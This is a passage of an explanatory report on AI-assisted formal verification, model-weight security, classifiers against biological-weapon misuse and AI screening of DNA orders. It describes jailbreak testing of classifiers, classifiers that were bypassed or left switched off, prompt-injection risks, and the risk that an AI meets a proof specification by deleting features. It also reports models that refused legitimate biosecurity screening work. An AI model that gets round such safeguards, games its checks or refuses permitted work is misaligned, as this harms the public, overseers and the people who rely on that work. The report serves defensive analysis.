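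The patches need more human attention than the proofs. A program that does nothing never crashes, so Claude could have met the specification by removing any feature that caused problems. To discourage this, the project penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged and audited every patch.

The proofs apply under narrow conditions:

| | What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
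|---|---|---|
| Use of the library | The calls that the harness makes | Other calls, or the same calls in another order |
| Input | Anything under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Property | The program ends normally, without memory errors or failed checks | Wrong results that the harness does not check for |
| Program | One thread, with all its code in a single file | Several threads, or libraries loaded while it runs |
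| Machine | A mathematical model of RISC-V and Linux | Other processors, and faults in real hardware |

Anthropic is publishing the proofs for libraries that needed no changes and the specifications it could not prove, so outsiders can check the successes and see some of the failures.

Claude's proofs for 123 libraries, which took a few weeks, are usually compared with the proof of seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines that took roughly two person-years to build and 20 to verify. The times are not directly comparable because the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes. Most of Claude's proofs show only that a test cannot fail, although some tests check for more than crashes, such as whether a file is unchanged after the library compresses and decompresses it. OpenNET also reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's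 version of zlib follows the published standard, and this proof is closer in kind to the seL4 proof.

Gains on a single, more demanding proof may be smaller. A presentation by Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes a project to verify part of the programming language Move. The project took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it, a speed-up of four or five times.

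### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

Lim and colleagues give a small example of a library that can pass and still contain the kind of error the proof is supposed to exclude. The library lets a program open a file-like object and read it in pieces. Before each read, it should compare the request with the amount of data left, but it compares the request with the total size instead. If the object holds 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice, only 24 bytes remain for the second read, so the library reads 16 bytes past the end.

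The harness opens the object, reads once and closes it. With a single read, the amount left and the total size are the same, so the harness never crashes and the proof is correct. Users who see the word "verified" may still think the library is safe however they use it.

Lim and colleagues want to replace these tests with "verification harnesses", which can make any sequence of calls that the library's rules allow. They used AI to build harnesses for 29 libraries and checked them by hand. Proving these harnesses is harder, because the proof has to cover sequences of any length and any state the library keeps between calls. They have released the harnesses as challenges for others to prove.

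A specification can also be wrong. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* mentions a 2024 paper that found ten errors in the specifications of real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon. AI can help draft specifications, but somebody still has to decide what the software is for.

Some attacks use effects that the specification does not cover. Suppose a program checks a secret code one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. The check takes slightly longer the more characters are correct before the first mistake, so an attacker who can measure the time can guess the code piece by piece, even if the program never crashes or reads past the end of a list. Researchers can add a rule about timing to the specification, but then their model of the processor has to describe timing accurately. A proof also cannot correct an administrator's mistake.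 If an administrator gives the wrong person access to a model's weights, a verified program will let that person in.

### From test programs to software in use

Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. A proof about a RISC-V program does not carry over to those processors, so their users can benefit from installing the patches but do not get the proof's guarantee.

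*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows why x86 code is harder to verify than RISC-V code. A routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in one standard library's RISC-V version and 316 in the version Leip's team had to verify. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have proved a security property for complete runs of an x86 program, but their proof assumes a particular processor and allows the program to crash while starting up.

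The DeepMind project gets closer to software that people use. Chaudhuri and colleagues worked with Signal's unmodified code, compiled for ARM, and proved much more than the absence of crashes. One property they proved is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a key today cannot use it to read earlier messages. But the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

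### Rewriting old code or verifying it as it is

People may not adopt verified replacements for old software. Developers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for encrypting internet traffic, but most people still use OpenSSL. One reason is that miTLS works differently from OpenSSL, so anyone who switches has to rewrite their own applications. Maintainers of a verified program must also update its proof whenever they add a feature. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod think there is too much software written in the older languages C and C++ to replace all of it.

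AI makes it more practical to verify software that people already use. Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO are working on Signal Shot, a public project to verify Signal's protocol and its existing code. The verification company Galois argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI could let defenders prove software secure instead of racing to patch each new flaw. Galois has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the results so far come from test programs.

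Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod propose a more gradual approach. Developers would first write a specification as a program that can judge whether the software's behaviour is allowed, and use it to make ordinary tests stricter. They could then prove the most important parts correct. This approach would bring benefits long before any proof is finished and expose mistakes in the specification early. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod see the main obstacle as one of incentives. Everyone depends on shared foundations such as the C language, so no single company has enough reason to pay for specifying them.

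### How much of the software around model weights could be covered

For existing software, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* offers a rough rule based on seL4, in which the work grows with the square of the program's length. Firecracker, which keeps cloud customers' programs apart, has about 50,000 lines, five times as many as seL4:

20 × 5² = 500 person-years

If AI made the work ten times faster, Firecracker would take 50 person-years, which a large company could afford. KVM, a part of Linux that does a similar job, has 150,000 lines and would take 450 person-years. The whole of Linux, with about 40 million lines, would take 32 million. The rule is based on a single kernel, and the essay predates the results of October 2026, so its estimates may be much too high for simple properties such as the absence of crashes. But even if AI made the work a thousand times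 faster, Linux would take 320,000 person-years.

An AI company would therefore do better to guard the weights with a few small programs and verify those. Some of the controls described earlier would suit this well. A program that limits outbound data has a very short specification, e.g. that no more than 1 megabyte leaves in any second. A program that enforces two-party approval must never release the weights unless two different people have agreed. Nobody appears to have published a proof of this kind for the software that guards a frontier model.

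Much of the remaining software would be difficult to cover. The programs that run large models use many threads and specialised chips, which the Anthropic and Theorem project's model of a computer does not include. The verified controls would also have to cover every route to the weights in order to protect them. If a technician connected the servers to a second network, the weights could leave through it, even with a proof that the limit on the first network worked.

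## AI that detects attempts to misuse models for biological weapons

Someone with an ordinary account can ask a model for help with a biological weapon even when software is verified and the model's weights are well guarded. The more the model could really help, the stricter the developer's checks on such requests need to be.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic measures its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The system card for Mythos 5.1, the report Anthropic published with the model, describes a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) associates known weapons with individuals and small groups who have few resources, and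 novel weapons with better-resourced teams and damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

Anthropic treats Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 models and puts all three below CB-2, but it has become less sure of that second judgement. In February it judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel weapons. When it released Mythos 5 in June, it called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

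Anthropic also reworded its threshold for novel weapons. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Mythos 5 would arguably have crossed the old threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new wording reasonable as a main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. He also thinks companies should keep to their thresholds even when crossing one seems harmless, because a company about to release a model can easily find reasons to make an exception.

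*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card*, an outside review of the public evidence, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but criticises how much that judgement depends on a few people. Anthropic may have used fewer than ten experts, and only three of them assessed help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also found no sign that Anthropic had asked anyone outside the company to check its conclusion.

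### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Models do very well on written biology tests, but a beginner also needs practical skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. No task involved a dangerous virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

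Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have come out ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, their trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. When they pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times,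 which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even if they did not finish.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker might use AI more skilfully than the participants, who had four hours of training in it. Forty per cent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work.

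The models have also improved since the summer of 2025. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Participants in the trial often got wrong answers about which materials to use, and newer models may well make fewer such mistakes. Improvements in written advice might help less with skills that people learn by watching and practising. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that a frontier model could do, and it provides little evidence of how much a 2026 model would help a trained biologist.

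### Six layers of protection

Anthropic does not rely on any single method to catch misuse. Its main layers examine different things:

| Layer | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking classifier | Each request, and the answer as the model writes it | Harmful work that looks like ordinary research |
| Later review | Stored conversations | Conversations the company did not keep |
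| Detection across requests | A customer's activity over days or weeks | Activity on other companies' models |
| Customer checks | Who the customer is | False identities and resold access |
| Bug bounties | Weaknesses that outsiders find in the classifiers, for a reward | Weaknesses nobody reports |
| Human investigators | Suspicious accounts and the links between them | Accounts that nothing has drawn attention to |

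Only the classifier can stop an answer before the user reads it. The other layers can lead Anthropic to close an account, fix a weakness or warn the authorities, but by then the user may already have received some help.

### How well blocking classifiers work

To build a classifier, Anthropic writes rules that separate permitted from forbidden content, generates example conversations that follow or break them, and trains a model to tell the two apart. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) described the first version, which used one classifier for requests and another for answers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also raised computing costs by 23 per cent.

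*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes three changes to the original system. The first replaces the separate classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own. This takes about 50 per cent more computing power than the original system. The second change puts a classifier that needs less computing power in front of it, to read everything and pass on about a tenth of the traffic. This classifier doesn't refuse requests, so its false alarms use a little computing time but don't affect users. The third change adds a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the main model already produces as it writes. The probe needs almost no extra computing power and detects some things that a separate classifier misses.

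The finished system costs less than a fortieth as much to run as the classifier from their first step. If that classifier cost half as much again as the 2025 version, the extra computing is now roughly:

23 per cent × 1.5 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.9 per cent

This comparison is rough because the classifiers guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues also ran the finished system in the background on real traffic, and it flagged 0.05 per cent. Nearly all of the flagged traffic was presumably harmless, because so few people are trying to make weapons.

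It is harder to say how many harmful requests the classifiers stop, because nobody can count the ones that get through unnoticed. Anthropic therefore pays people to attack the system. These testers look for a universal jailbreak, a method of asking that gets a model to answer most of the forbidden questions in a field. Cunningham and colleagues gave them eight questions about weapons and counted a serious weakness whenever one method got more than five answered in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design, and two in 226,000 attempts on the classifier that reads requests and answers together. The rate fell by about half, but the newer rate is very uncertain because it is based on only two weaknesses.

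The finished system performed best. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that got all eight questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Before the researchers added the probe, the paid testers had also failed to find such a method, but experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and considerable effort. Whether testing uncovers a jailbreak therefore depends partly on who does it. Mowshowitz notes that the UK's AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

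Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because it expects that someone developing a weapon would need help many times over several weeks. But Mowshowitz argues that a capable group might be missing only one piece of knowledge and could get it in a single conversation.

### What biologists lose

The 0.05 per cent figure does not reflect what biologists experience with Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked so that people in other fields could use it while the company refined the classifier. When the classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers it, so students and patients with everyday questions about biology or health often got the weaker model.

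In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from experts, retrained the classifier and reported that about 85 per cent fewer biology requests now went to the weaker model. Doctors and students gained most. Fable 5 still does not answer requests in virology, toxicology or molecular design, and Anthropic admits that biologists cannot yet use it for professional research or drug development. It defends the restriction on the grounds that useful and harmful work can look very similar. For instance, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

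The restriction also hinders defence, because the people who develop vaccines and treatments against a biological attack ask many of the questions that the classifier blocks. To address this, Anthropic now has a Life Sciences Verification Program, which checks who people are and gives approved professionals access to its models with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* also says that the company is working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models for life scientists, and that it has enrolled the first participants.

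Each exemption creates an account that is worth hijacking. An attacker might try prompt injection, planting text in material that an exempt customer's AI agent reads so that the agent works for the attacker. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes meaningful help with a weapon by this route as extremely unlikely. Criminals already have a strong financial reason to hijack agents for free computing, and no large operation of that kind appears to have succeeded. This is somewhat reassuring, but a person working on one weapon would need far less computing than a criminal business.

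### Thirty days of stored conversations

A company can detect a pattern across many requests only if it keeps them. Each step in developing a weapon may look like ordinary research, and the purpose may become clear only when someone reads several weeks of work together. Anthropic is therefore moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers already had to accept this to use Fable 5 when it came out.

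Some customers had agreements that Anthropic would store nothing. A hospital or law firm may handle information it has promised to keep confidential, and a thief could steal any stored copy or a court could demand it. The blogger who summarised the August report expects some highly regulated organisations to leave. Customers do get some protection in return. Anthropic says it has seen attackers use stolen accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests.

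Thirty days may also be too short for a project that lasts months, unless something looks suspicious early on. A longer period would catch more misuse but reduce privacy further. As with employees' messages, one compromise would be to let staff read only what software flags.

### Eleven months without classifiers

All these figures are for classifiers that are switched on. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had left the classifiers off for a large group of people for nearly a year. Most of what follows comes from The Next Web's account.

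AI companies pay contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers, and use the ratings in training. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these biological classifiers, until April 2026, the classifiers did not block anything on the platforms its contractors used. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The firms that hired the contractors were responsible for vetting them, and Anthropic says many of these firms could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers CB-1 covers. Before April 2026, such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these firms.

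The cause was a setting meant for Anthropic's internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the records of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached the staff who review suspicious conversations. Anthropic published its first risk report in February, while the gap was open, without considering the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the risk that known weapons posed in February from "very low" to "low".

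Anthropic still had the conversations themselves, and it used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors had written. If a person had spent one minute on each exchange, the job would have taken more than 2.2 million hours, or about 1,100 years of full-time work. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Who wrote the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 |
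| Contractors whose task was to test the safeguards | 378 |
| Everyone else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 transcripts in the last group and 30 randomly chosen ones from the safeguard tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered topics with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short.

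This is good evidence that there was no large-scale or obvious misuse, but weaker evidence that there was none at all, because that depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses a dangerous conversation. The Next Web does not mention any check of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag. Anthropic could estimate the miss rate by counting how many conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag in the safeguard tests, where contractors deliberately asked dangerous questions.

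The episode supports the case for AI review, since no human team could have searched so many conversations. But the search came months too late to stop anyone, and it depended on Anthropic having kept the transcripts. One wrong setting had disabled two apparently separate layers, the classifier and the records that might have revealed the problem. Neither a more accurate classifier nor another thousand hours of testing would have helped, because no working classifier was checking the requests. To find such gaps, a company could regularly send a harmless phrase that the classifier should always block through each route to its models, and raise an alarm if a model answers.

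Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist that it does not know about. Another occurred in the same month, April 2026, when the contractors who exploited a flaw to get an API key could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, also with no biological classifiers to block requests. Mowshowitz writes that if someone told him they had beaten Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that they had bypassed the classifiers rather than fooled them.

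### Cases from the September 2026 threat report

Anthropic's September threat report describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had published such evidence before. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim they meant harm, so the cases are not foiled attacks. They are more useful for showing what each layer of detection picked up.

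In one case, the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for experiments that could have made a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application presented the work as civilian, but it was to take place at a military research institute, which prompted Anthropic to investigate further. Its investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The classifier had stopped the requests, but finding the network behind them took human investigation. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

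In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a virus that could cause a pandemic if it adapted to people. Because classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, the researcher used two weaker models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks they gave only limited, mostly clerical help. In February, Sonnet 4 was the most capable model that Anthropic offered with only its lighter protections, so the company seems to have applied its stronger protections to roughly the right models.

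The classifier did little to stop the other three researchers, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons. For one of them, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how a family of viruses escapes the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The other two worked on toxins that might lead to medicines or weapons.

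Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it regards as adversarial. It found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. There is no way to tell from these projects how many others it missed.

Anthropic concludes from these cases that a classifier cannot allow all the good uses and block all the bad ones when the purpose of a request cannot be determined from its text. It wants to offer its strongest biological abilities only to users it has vetted. That makes it more reliant on customer checks, which people in several of these cases had already evaded. For its contractors, Anthropic had left such checks to outside firms.

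### Models that nobody monitors

A developer can use these layers only on models it runs itself. The platform in the first case took advantage of this by using a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic could ban the platform's accounts, but it had no control over the other model's answers.

Open-weight models run without any of these layers. Stolen models do too, so Anthropic counts protecting its weights among its defences against biological misuse. Models distilled from another model's answers also lack these layers, and Anthropic found that they can gain dangerous biological abilities even if few of those answers are about biology.

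As unmonitored models improve, a person who wants help with a weapon will have less reason to risk asking a monitored one. The first chance to detect them may then come outside the AI companies, for example when they try to order DNA.

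## AI in the screening of DNA orders

An AI model can write out the sequence of a gene, but a laboratory needs the physical DNA to put that gene into a living cell. Laboratories commonly order it online from companies that build DNA to a customer's specification. In 2002, scientists showed that chemical synthesis could produce a whole virus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces DNA synthesis screening back to that experiment. Private organisations responded first, and in the mid-2000s they developed screening software that DNA makers could use voluntarily.

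*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) calls DNA synthesis a "choke point" in the use of AI to engineer proteins. A company can check an order without knowing where the design came from, so the check applies equally to customers who used a monitored model, an open-weight model, a stolen model or no AI at all.

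### How a company screens an order

Screening software compares each order with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, the software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes, and flags matches above a set threshold. The company selling the DNA also checks whether the customer and their institution are what they appear to be and whether the stated purpose makes sense. If the software flags an order, a staff member looks for evidence that the customer needs the sequence, may ask for a grant award or a safety approval, and then decides whether to ship the order.

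A match is not evidence of bad intent, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests order such sequences all the time. Much therefore depends on the customer check, which is also the expensive part. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, cite estimates that for a flagged order, checking the sequence costs £0.53 and checking the customer costs £73. If a tool wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 100,000 harmless orders, the customer checks would cost:

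1,000 × £73 = £73,000

Screening software works well on known sequences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent developers of screening tools a set of test sequences without revealing which were dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports that every tool caught more than 95 per cent of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97 per cent of all the sequences correctly. Some of the disagreements between tools arose because developers define "of concern" differently, and better software would not settle these.

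### Proteins that are not on any list

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Different chains can fold into similar shapes. AI design tools can propose proteins that evolution never produced. This makes the tools valuable in medicine, but it also means that a database of known sequences may contain no close match for a protein they design.

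Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry in autumn 2023 that AI-designed variants of harmful proteins could evade the screening of DNA orders, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. The resulting study, by Wittmann and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The team used open-source design software to generate variants of harmful proteins (roughly 76,000 variants of 72 proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*) and ran them through four screening tools. The tools flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the variants. The team then developed updates that greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work, though the updated tools still missed about 3 per cent of those.

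The whole study took place on computers and nobody made any of the proteins, so "most likely to work" is itself a prediction. *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies* describes a laboratory follow-up with harmless proteins, which found that the common design models of early 2024 could not reliably rewrite a given protein. The follow-up suggests that the original result overstated the danger at the time, but it is weaker evidence about the design tools of late 2026.

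In July 2026, some of the same researchers reported a harder test of the updated software, using short pieces of the redesigned genes. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cut 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 pieces. Two of the four tools performed well on pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. The researchers conclude that updated tools are effective against widely used design software.

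That conclusion rests only on designs that at least three of the four tools had already flagged at full length. The researchers were asking whether cutting up a detectable design hides it, so the result provides little evidence about designs the tools had missed. They also expect screening software to fail if design tools become able to make working proteins that barely resemble natural ones, which current design tools seem largely unable to do.

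The detailed data could help someone evade screening, so the team does not publish them. Researchers have to apply for access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) in Geneva. The follow-up also identifies the tools only by number. This protects the companies that use the weaker ones, but it means DNA makers cannot use the paper to choose which one to buy.

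### Predicting what a sequence does

A longer-lasting solution might be to predict what a protein would do instead of checking what it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is possible because working proteins are rare and obey common physical rules. Even for a simple task such as binding to another molecule, fewer than one sequence in 100 billion may work. The sequences that work share patterns that an AI model could learn, including some that are hard to see in the sequence itself.

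To screen a DNA order, a model only has to determine whether one particular harmful function can be confidently ruled out. It doesn't have to predict everything a protein might do, which is far beyond current models. Abel and colleagues propose small specialist models, each trained on examples with and without a particular function. A model would clear the order, flag it as probably having the function, or return an uncertain result, and a person would review the order in the last two cases. The proposal starts with toxins, whose workings scientists understand comparatively well, and leaves more complicated functions, such as evading the immune system, until later.

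Many specialist models would produce many false alarms. Suppose that a company runs 50 of them, that each wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless orders, and that their mistakes are independent. The share of harmless orders that at least one model flags is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 per cent

Abel and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest an ensemble that combines several predictions into one profile of a protein. They also point out that the training data are themselves dangerous, since a record of which changes preserve a harmful function would help an attacker. Under their plan, a few secure institutions would hold the data, and DNA makers would receive only the finished models.

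Screening DNA orders by predicted function is still mostly at the research stage. Some screening tools already contain elements of function prediction, but Wittmann and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no system built around it was ready for use. They also do not know whether a 50-nucleotide piece of a heavily redesigned gene contains enough information for any model to recognise its function.

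AI design tools could also mark their own designs. Google DeepMind has built SynthID Bio, a proof of concept that watermarks AI-generated proteins without degrading their function, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A DNA maker could use the watermark to learn where a design came from. A missing watermark would prove little, since natural proteins have none and nobody can force every tool's developer to add one.

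### Keeping the software up to date

Abel and colleagues want DNA makers to report anonymised patterns in the orders they flag, so that developers can retrain the screening models quickly. Small models suit this because developers can replace one without rebuilding the rest, and an attacker who had studied last month's version could not rely on what they had learned. The 2025 study shows that updates can work, but the cycle has been slow. Two years passed between when Horvitz first became worried and when the paper was published, although the team distributed its updates earlier.

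### Orders split among suppliers

Each company sees only its own orders. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* warns that someone could buy harmless-looking parts from separate sellers and combine them, which checks on individual sequences would not reveal. AI could help work out what a set of pieces would form together. Abel and colleagues mention analysing pooled orders as one answer to the problem of short pieces.

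Linking orders placed with different DNA suppliers is at least as much a data problem as an AI problem. Suppliers have good reasons not to share records, because they compete with one another and a customer's orders can reveal an unpatented drug. A screening service that works for several suppliers would be better placed to link their orders, provided that its contracts allow it to. Nobody appears to have published a test of AI that links orders across suppliers.

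### Helping the people who check customers

Helping with customer checks is the proposed use of AI with the best evidence. Acelas and colleagues paired each of 41 real researchers, many of whom had published work on sequences of concern, with an invented order. Five language models had to confirm each researcher's employer, the type of institution and the owner of the email address, search a sanctions list, and find relevant earlier work. Two experts did the same tasks by hand.

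The best configuration, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to specialist databases, was right about whether to raise a concern in 90.2 per cent of decisions, compared with 89.0 per cent for the experts. With four decisions per customer, the difference is about two decisions in 164. Screening cost $1.18 per customer instead of $14.04 and took 2.5 minutes instead of 15.6.

Most of the remaining cost is for human review. The AI's research cost about 10 cents, and the other $1.08 paid for a person to spend a little over a minute reading the report and deciding what to do with the order. Acelas and colleagues insist that this decision should stay with people. But a reviewer who spends so little time is largely trusting the report, so the company may well act on a mistake in it.

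None of the 41 customers in the experiment was trying to deceive anyone. In a separate test with one fabricated customer, all ten AI configurations noticed most of the warning signs, but eight accepted a fake company that resembled a real one. A dishonest customer might also try prompt injection through a form or a web page. Acelas and colleagues recommend keeping customers' text separate from the AI's instructions and checking its conclusions against official records.

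Screening may also mean longer waits or more questions for honest customers who leave few public traces, such as students, technicians, new companies and many researchers in poorer countries. The sample under-represented these customers because it could include only people who could be found online.

The two experts also co-wrote the study, and one of them builds screening software for a living. Neither had special training for the task, so professional screeners might do better. The team had to leave out several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because they often refused the work on biosecurity grounds. The safeguards that hold back vaccine researchers can therefore also obstruct people who screen DNA orders.

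### Current rules

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued NSTM-6, a national policy on DNA synthesis screening. It replaces a 2024 framework, which ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US government page, describes as a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. NSTM-6 adds outside testing and penalties, whereas the earlier framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

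| | Instrument | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | NSTM-6, in full force from October 2027 | Researchers with federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 and still a draft in July 2026 | Would bind providers of "biotechnology products of concern" |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance | Nobody, since it is voluntary |

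NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the American rules. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The screening services also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. These reports could help investigators connect attempts at different companies, but only if at least some of the orders are flagged. A researcher who violates the rules can lose up to five years of federal funding, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

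The European proposal would require sellers to assess whether a customer has a legitimate need, much as banks have to know their customers. *Closing the implementation gap* notes that IBBIS already offers free, open-source screening software, so a small European company could screen orders without paying for software. The cost of staff to follow up on the results is harder to remove.

National rules can affect suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that foreign suppliers may screen orders so that they can sell in the American market, even without a treaty. This seems plausible for large companies with American customers, but much less so for a supplier that sells only at home.

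### Private buyers, old machines and secrecy

The American policy is enforced through federal funding, so it does not bind a private laboratory or a person who pays for their own DNA. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for screening to become law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial interest in such a law, because competitors that skip the checks can charge less. Two bills before Congress would go further than the policy, and NTI wants legislators to merge them into one that covers every supplier.

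Benchtop synthesisers let buyers make DNA in their own laboratories without going through an outside company. NSTM-6 requires new machines to block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, except for limited offline use. Machines already in laboratories are exempt. Gigi Gronvall, of Johns Hopkins University, is concerned that people could misuse these older machines (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange them.

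NIST may also be unable to do everything the policy requires. The agency has to write the standards, maintain the list of sequences, and test software and suppliers, all "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford, who welcomes the policy as real progress, told *Science* that the money might not arrive.

Secrecy is harder to judge. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out goals for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, the share of all suppliers that would recognise a dangerous order is:

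0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent

More than a quarter of suppliers would still miss it, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers those are. An attacker who has to guess risks being reported to the authorities with each attempt.

But secrecy also shields careless suppliers from criticism, and outsiders cannot check a secret list. Secrecy also conflicts with certification, because researchers need to know which suppliers have passed, and anyone who can see that list can see who is missing from it. A law covering every supplier would ease this conflict, since there would be fewer weak suppliers to hide.

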